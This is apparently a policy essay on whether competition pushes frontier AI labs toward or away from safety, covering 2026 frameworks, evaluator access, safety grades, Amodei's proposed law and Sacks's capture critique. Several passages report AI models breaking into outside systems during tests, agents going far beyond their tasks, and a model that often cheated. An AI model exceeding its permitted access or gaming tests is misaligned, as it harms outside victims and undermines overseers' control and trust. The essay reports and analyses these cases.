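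By 2026, legal requirements had more influence on developers' safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet specific regulatory obligations, and Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company may give regulators one document and follow another. A law can require every developer to publish a framework, but someone also has to check what developers actually do.

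### What happened after the practices spread

The promise to admit outside evaluators spread much faster. Amodei made it on 12 September 2026, and Altman matched it almost at once. No law required either promise, and the White House Accord was more than two weeks away. Competition for a good reputation is therefore a likely explanation for OpenAI's promise.

Competition may explain the promise, but it explains less about the agreements OpenAI signed in November, after the accord and around the time of California's suit. Those may have resulted from government pressure, and ITPro concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act.

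The practice also narrowed as the companies implemented it. Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in, but thezvi argues that neither has given them an employee's full access, because even a well-meaning lab has trade secrets to protect. The dispute over what evaluators may publish also suggests that the practice narrowed.

Public disclosure of accidents also spread within weeks. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reported on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins of its own. Meta disclosed one on 5 August. Google waited until 18 September to report that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, and did so after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.

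Anthropic's review looks like the kind of imitation Amodei has in mind, although Anthropic was learning from a competitor's failure. Journalists did more than imitation to bring about Google's disclosure. All the companies also had legal reasons to tell the victims, and a company usually looks better if it admits a problem early than if a newspaper exposes it.

The weaker promises about pausing may have spread as well. In April 2025, OpenAI made its protections depend on a competitor's conduct, and ten months later Anthropic made its pledge to pause depend on its lead. Anthropic may have reached that position independently. But if developers copy each other's good practices to avoid looking worse, each risks less by dropping a promise after another has done so, and under competition alone no one can stop it.

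### Grades for the developers

An independent scorecard could show whether careless developers are catching up with careful ones. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute collects public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of experts grades each company in six areas, including its risk assessments, safety framework and what it shares with the public. The table gives the overall grades for five American developers.

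| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |

The grades are consistent with a race to the top among the three leaders. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic, and Google DeepMind moved closer. But the grades of xAI and Meta did not change, and under that theory they are the companies that most need to improve. Small changes over five months are weak evidence for or against the theory, since the institute changed some of its criteria and reviewers between the two editions.

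The grades are also a better measure of what companies publish than of what they do. OpenAI deserves credit for naming its outside testers in its survey answer about o3, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the answer how long the testers had. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it isn't neutral about the industry. That could make its grades harsh overall, though it wouldn't obviously favour one developer over another.

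A more serious problem appeared in 2026, when the three companies with the highest grades all reported that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Meta reported a similar case. A customer who had chosen a developer by its grade would have learned little from the grade about whether the developer could contain its own models. These incidents don't show that the companies' grades were wrong, because the better-graded companies may run more dangerous tests and look harder for accidents.

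Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems, because a company can't improve its score by publishing a better policy. But a single company grade based on these tests would hide differences between the company's models. Gray Swan found, for example, that one Google model was the best at resisting hidden instructions and another often cheated.

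## What developers, their employees and officials say about the pressure

Amodei promotes the race to the top, but he doesn't think it is enough. In the essay describing it, he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks Congress to regulate companies like his own. Executives, employees and officials know things about this pressure that outsiders can't observe, but many of them stand to gain if people believe them. Their statements are better evidence when they saw the decisions they describe and spoke against their own interests.

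### Why Amodei wants a binding law

CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June 2025 Amodei wanted a national disclosure standard because companies' incentive to be open about risks might change as models became more powerful. Eight months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's CEO wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His September essay went further and called for a slower pace. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"* gives his two main reasons: models were speeding up work on their own successors, and a group of AI agents had gone far beyond its task during a test. He admitted that Anthropic had seen milder problems of the same kind.

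In November Amodei welcomed the White House Accord but argued that voluntary promises were not enough, because a single company backing out of its commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is a good argument, because four careful labs can't protect a hospital from an attacker who uses a fifth lab's model. But a law that binds only American developers has the same weakness. Amodei's answer is to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, so that American labs keep enough of a lead to be careful.

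### His five principles

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, gives a fairly full summary of what he wants Congress to require:

- **Risk assessments.** A developer would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents publicly but could send sensitive details only to evaluators or regulators.
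- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test for national-security risks and try to steal the developer's secrets. The government could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would admit evaluators with employee-like access, as banks admit supervisors. They could be officials or staff of licensed private organisations.
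- **A waiting period.** A developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work.
- **Capability thresholds.** A qualified agency, for which he suggests CAISI under its new name, would set the protections required at each level of capability. It could block a model that lacked them even if the model posed no imminent danger.

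Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also rejects giving companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for compliance, a trade that would suit developers. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he writes that safety requires "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone". His position agrees with Shavell's model and disagrees with Sacks.

The fourth principle is the newest, and its effect depends on how quickly models follow one another. Suppose a lab finishes a better model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, the newest model could work on its successor for only the last 30 days. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, it could do so for 106 days. If models came every 60 days, the 90-day wait would prevent each one from helping with its immediate successor. But the lab could still use older models throughout, and nothing would limit how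 much the new one contributed once the wait was over.

For that reason Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks the plan is too weak. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in it would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. They also want a pause in advanced development until federal rules are in place.

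Other critics think the plan would slow American labs too much. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait delayed the next model by 90 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down, that lead would be gone after two to four generations of models. The real delay would probably be shorter because older models could keep working, but the calculation shows why he attaches export controls to a safety plan.

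### What Anthropic does in Washington

Anthropic benefits from looking careful. Before the company's share sale, the analyst Carolina Milanesi said that "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for", according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. TheWrap adds that a slower pace would lower Wall Street's expectations of how fast the company must move, and frontier models are expensive. But Anthropic has kept selling new products while asking for restraint. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month as the essay, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

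The brokerage Wedbush expected no material near-term change in Anthropic's revenue or computing costs from the essay, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Anthropic's lobbying is more of a problem for Amodei's credibility. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of the essay, told his followers that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. Common Dreams describes the bill as an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. In the essay, Amodei asks for the opposite on both points. Bullock says the company's "party line" seems to be that the draft was a mistake, but he doesn't believe it.

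Amodei has since promised to make a strong law one of his top priorities. To find out whether he means it, Bullock proposes that someone write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

### OpenAI's complaint about its rivals

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released a memo, *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They say that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that without shared standards the more careful developers will be at a disadvantage.

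Altman and Brockman took part in the decision to pause, so they know better than outsiders what they feared losing. But they give no figure, and OpenAI's reported revenue rose a great deal around that time, so the loss may have been in research time rather than customers. OpenAI also had reason to present itself as responsible, because California had sued it two weeks earlier, and it would benefit if competitors had to stop whenever it did. Altman wrote that limits on AI were "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but this is less persuasive because he lost nothing by saying it.

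The memo proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be how well people can monitor what a model is doing.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, the standard formula is

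perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice models predict fragments of words.) A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better.

A single number such as perplexity makes it harder for a lab to argue that its model falls below a threshold, but only if every lab measures it on the same text. Otherwise, a lab that wanted to avoid the next set of safeguards could choose a text on which its model did badly. Perplexity also measures general ability, so two models could predict text equally well even if later training had made one much better at hacking. This is a good reason to use other tests alongside it, as OpenAI suggests.

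OpenAI has begun to publish its own perplexity figures, although it considers them commercially sensitive. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* links this to an essay of 22 November in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for shared measures of progress. But perplexity measures how capable a lab's models are, while the complaint in the memo is that OpenAI can't see how careful other labs are. In the Armstrong model, learning that a rival is close behind can make a lab take fewer precautions. Evidence about safeguards would do more than perplexity figures to solve the problem that Altman and Brockman describe.

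The memo doesn't say who would enforce the standards. If the labs enforced them on themselves, OpenAI would still have to trust its rivals.

### Warnings from staff

Employees see more than outsiders and usually have less to gain from a new law than their chief executives. In September Jacob Coxon, a scientist who had left Anthropic, warned that the people building AI knew it "could kill us all" within the decade. Another Anthropic employee agreed and put the chance above 10%, TheWrap reported. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, so he probably did not speak out for financial gain.

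These warnings are about how dangerous AI is, but they don't show that competition makes it more dangerous, since a researcher could expect a catastrophe even from a company with no rivals. People who resign publicly are also likely to be among the most worried. A company with thousands of employees could produce dozens of such warnings even if most of its staff thought the company was careful.

Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued that Anthropic's safety standards may have little reach if competing labs lack trust, communication and shared standards, according to EconoTimes. Altman and Brockman, of rival OpenAI, describe a similar problem, though both companies would also like their rivals to be bound by the same rules.

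### Those who trust the companies more

Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). In May 2025 he had called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but said there was no evidence to justify the level of alarm (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). AI agents have broken into several organisations since then, so his claim about the evidence is weaker now. Sacks made his career as a technology investor, so he knows startups and has some sympathy for them, but he doesn't see inside the labs.

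His practical objection is delay. In August he called Hassabis's proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China caught up.

Whether a queue forms depends mainly on how many models need approval. New models have taken the lead on Epoch AI's index about 0.6 times a month. If only those needed a 30-day review, the regulator would be reviewing an average of 0.6 models at a time. If the rule covered ten times as many, it would be reviewing six and might well fall behind. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a broad law than a narrow one.

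Hassett also prefers to leave most of these worries to the private sector. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects companies to restrain themselves. He wrote in September that alignment, the work of making models do what people intend, could be "the gating factor for scaling" as Meta approached the frontier, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He argues that people need agents they can trust, which supports Sacks's claim about customers. But Meta was behind the leaders, so Wang was describing what it might do later. A company trying to catch up also has little reason to welcome a compulsory slowdown.

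Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent accidents during internal deployment.

President Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns as "things that won't happen" and added that "whoever wins with AI wins". He offered no evidence for the first claim. The second is a problem for anyone who wants the government to be a neutral judge, because a president who sees AI as a race between countries may accept the same risks as a lab racing its competitors. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Hot Air.

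### How regulation could protect the leading labs

Companies usually oppose rules for their own products, but Vice-President JD Vance remarked in September that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". Sacks thinks the leading labs are doing so because they want regulatory capture, and since at least October 2025 he has accused Anthropic of pursuing it.

His argument begins with costs that don't depend on a company's size. If complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion, but 40% for a startup that earns $50 million. The startup may have to sell itself or leave the market, and the large developer would then have one fewer competitor.

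This matters only if the law covers the startup, so much of the dispute is about where to set the threshold. Laws often define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. Sacks says that sample legislation from Anthropic sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOPs, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. The table compares the thresholds that Hot Air mentions. Its last column assumes a developer that now trains with 10²⁴ FLOPs and doubles that every year.

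| Training computation | Where it applies | Share of today's frontier | Years until the developer reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | EU definition; Anthropic's draft, according to Sacks | 1% | 3.3 |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | California and New York | 10% | 6.6 |
| 10²⁷ FLOPs | Roughly today's leading models | 100% | 10 |

A threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore cover many more companies over time even if Congress never changed it. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, Sacks also argues that a startup that only adapts a downloadable model of that size would "presumably" take on all the duties.

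If the law requires developers to admit outside testers, and the few qualified testers have links to Anthropic, the company's friends could end up supervising its competitors. Hot Air claims that these testing organisations are separate from Anthropic in law but not in practice. It supports this with gossip about private lives and gives no example of a biased test. The concern about money and past employment is more serious, but Amodei's plan would allow government staff to do the testing instead.

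Competition from cheap Chinese models gives Anthropic a financial motive to ask for regulation. Hot Air reports that Chinese developers released flagship models for anyone to download nearly every month in 2026, and that some cost as little as one-thirtieth of the price of American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. A safety law that slowed only American labs would make this competition worse for Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to protect profits. Amodei's other requests, for restrictions on chips, data centres and distillation, fit a profit motive better because they would all hurt Chinese competitors directly, whatever their effect on safety.

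Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, worries that if rules cover only the frontier labs, those labs will use the many lawyers they can afford to write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. No threshold for coverage can fully remove this concern, because a successful challenger eventually has to cross it. But by then the challenger can afford a frontier training run. If that run cost $400 million, spending another $20 million on compliance would add 5%, which is unlikely to decide whether the challenger enters the market.

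Capture can also make a law too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can reliably judge the future dangers of each model. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. Bullock's complaint about the October draft is similar. Sacks was probably attacking the same draft that month. If so, both criticisms could be right, in which case the bill would have covered many small companies while doing little to restrain the large ones.

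### How much the motive matters

Anthropic replies that the legislation it has supported exempts small developers. Amodei writes that the rules he favours apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". California's law fits that description because it has a revenue threshold, but the reported 10²⁵ threshold does not, unless the draft contains an exemption that Sacks leaves out.

Congress could remove most of this problem by setting a higher threshold, adding a minimum revenue, and raising the threshold as the frontier advances. Sacks has not ruled out such limits. In October he wrote that some ideas in the Anthropic draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

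In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a different safeguard, a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing, promote competition and protect personal data. An agency responsible for competition would at least have to consider whether a safety rule was shutting out small developers. But it might have to choose between its goals, and a large agency with many powers gives lobbyists more decisions to try to influence.

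Anthropic's claim about competition could be true even if the company wants to hurt its rivals, but that motive would make the claim weaker evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that competition forces labs to take shortcuts. Suppose also that a leading lab would ask for regulation 90% of the time if competition does force shortcuts, and 60% of the time if it doesn't, because rules would still hurt its rivals. Hearing the request should then raise that person's confidence only from 50% to 60%. If the lab were equally likely to ask in both cases, the request shouldn't change that person's confidence at all.

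Admissions that could harm the company making them deserve more weight. Critics and future plaintiffs could use Amodei's statement, quoted by thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" against his company. OpenAI's admission to California that it had repeatedly lost control of agents has already helped the state sue it. Neither admission proves that competition was the cause, but a company seeking only commercial advantage would have had good reason to keep quiet about both.

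A bill in Congress may soon test whether these people are sincere. The Democrats' midterm victories and growing public concern have made legislation more likely, according to Denar's *Anthropic и OpenAi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A bill with the blocking powers Amodei proposes and a threshold near today's frontier would bind Anthropic but exempt most startups. If Anthropic opposed such a bill, that would support Bullock's view of its lobbying, and if Sacks still objected, his reason would have to be something other than the cost to small companies.
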